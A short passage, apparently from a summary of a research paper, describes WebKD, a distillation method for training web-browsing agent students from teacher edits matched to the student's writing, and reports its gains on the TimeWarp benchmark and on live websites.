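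WebKD therefore gives the teacher samples of the student's writing and prompts it to match them. During training, WebKD gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely, and keeps the rest close to what the student would have written. On TimeWarp, a benchmark that presents websites in designs from different periods, students trained this way scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained with alternatives, including plain cloning, reinforcement learning and unadapted teacher edits. The gains carried over to unseen versions of the sites and to live websites.
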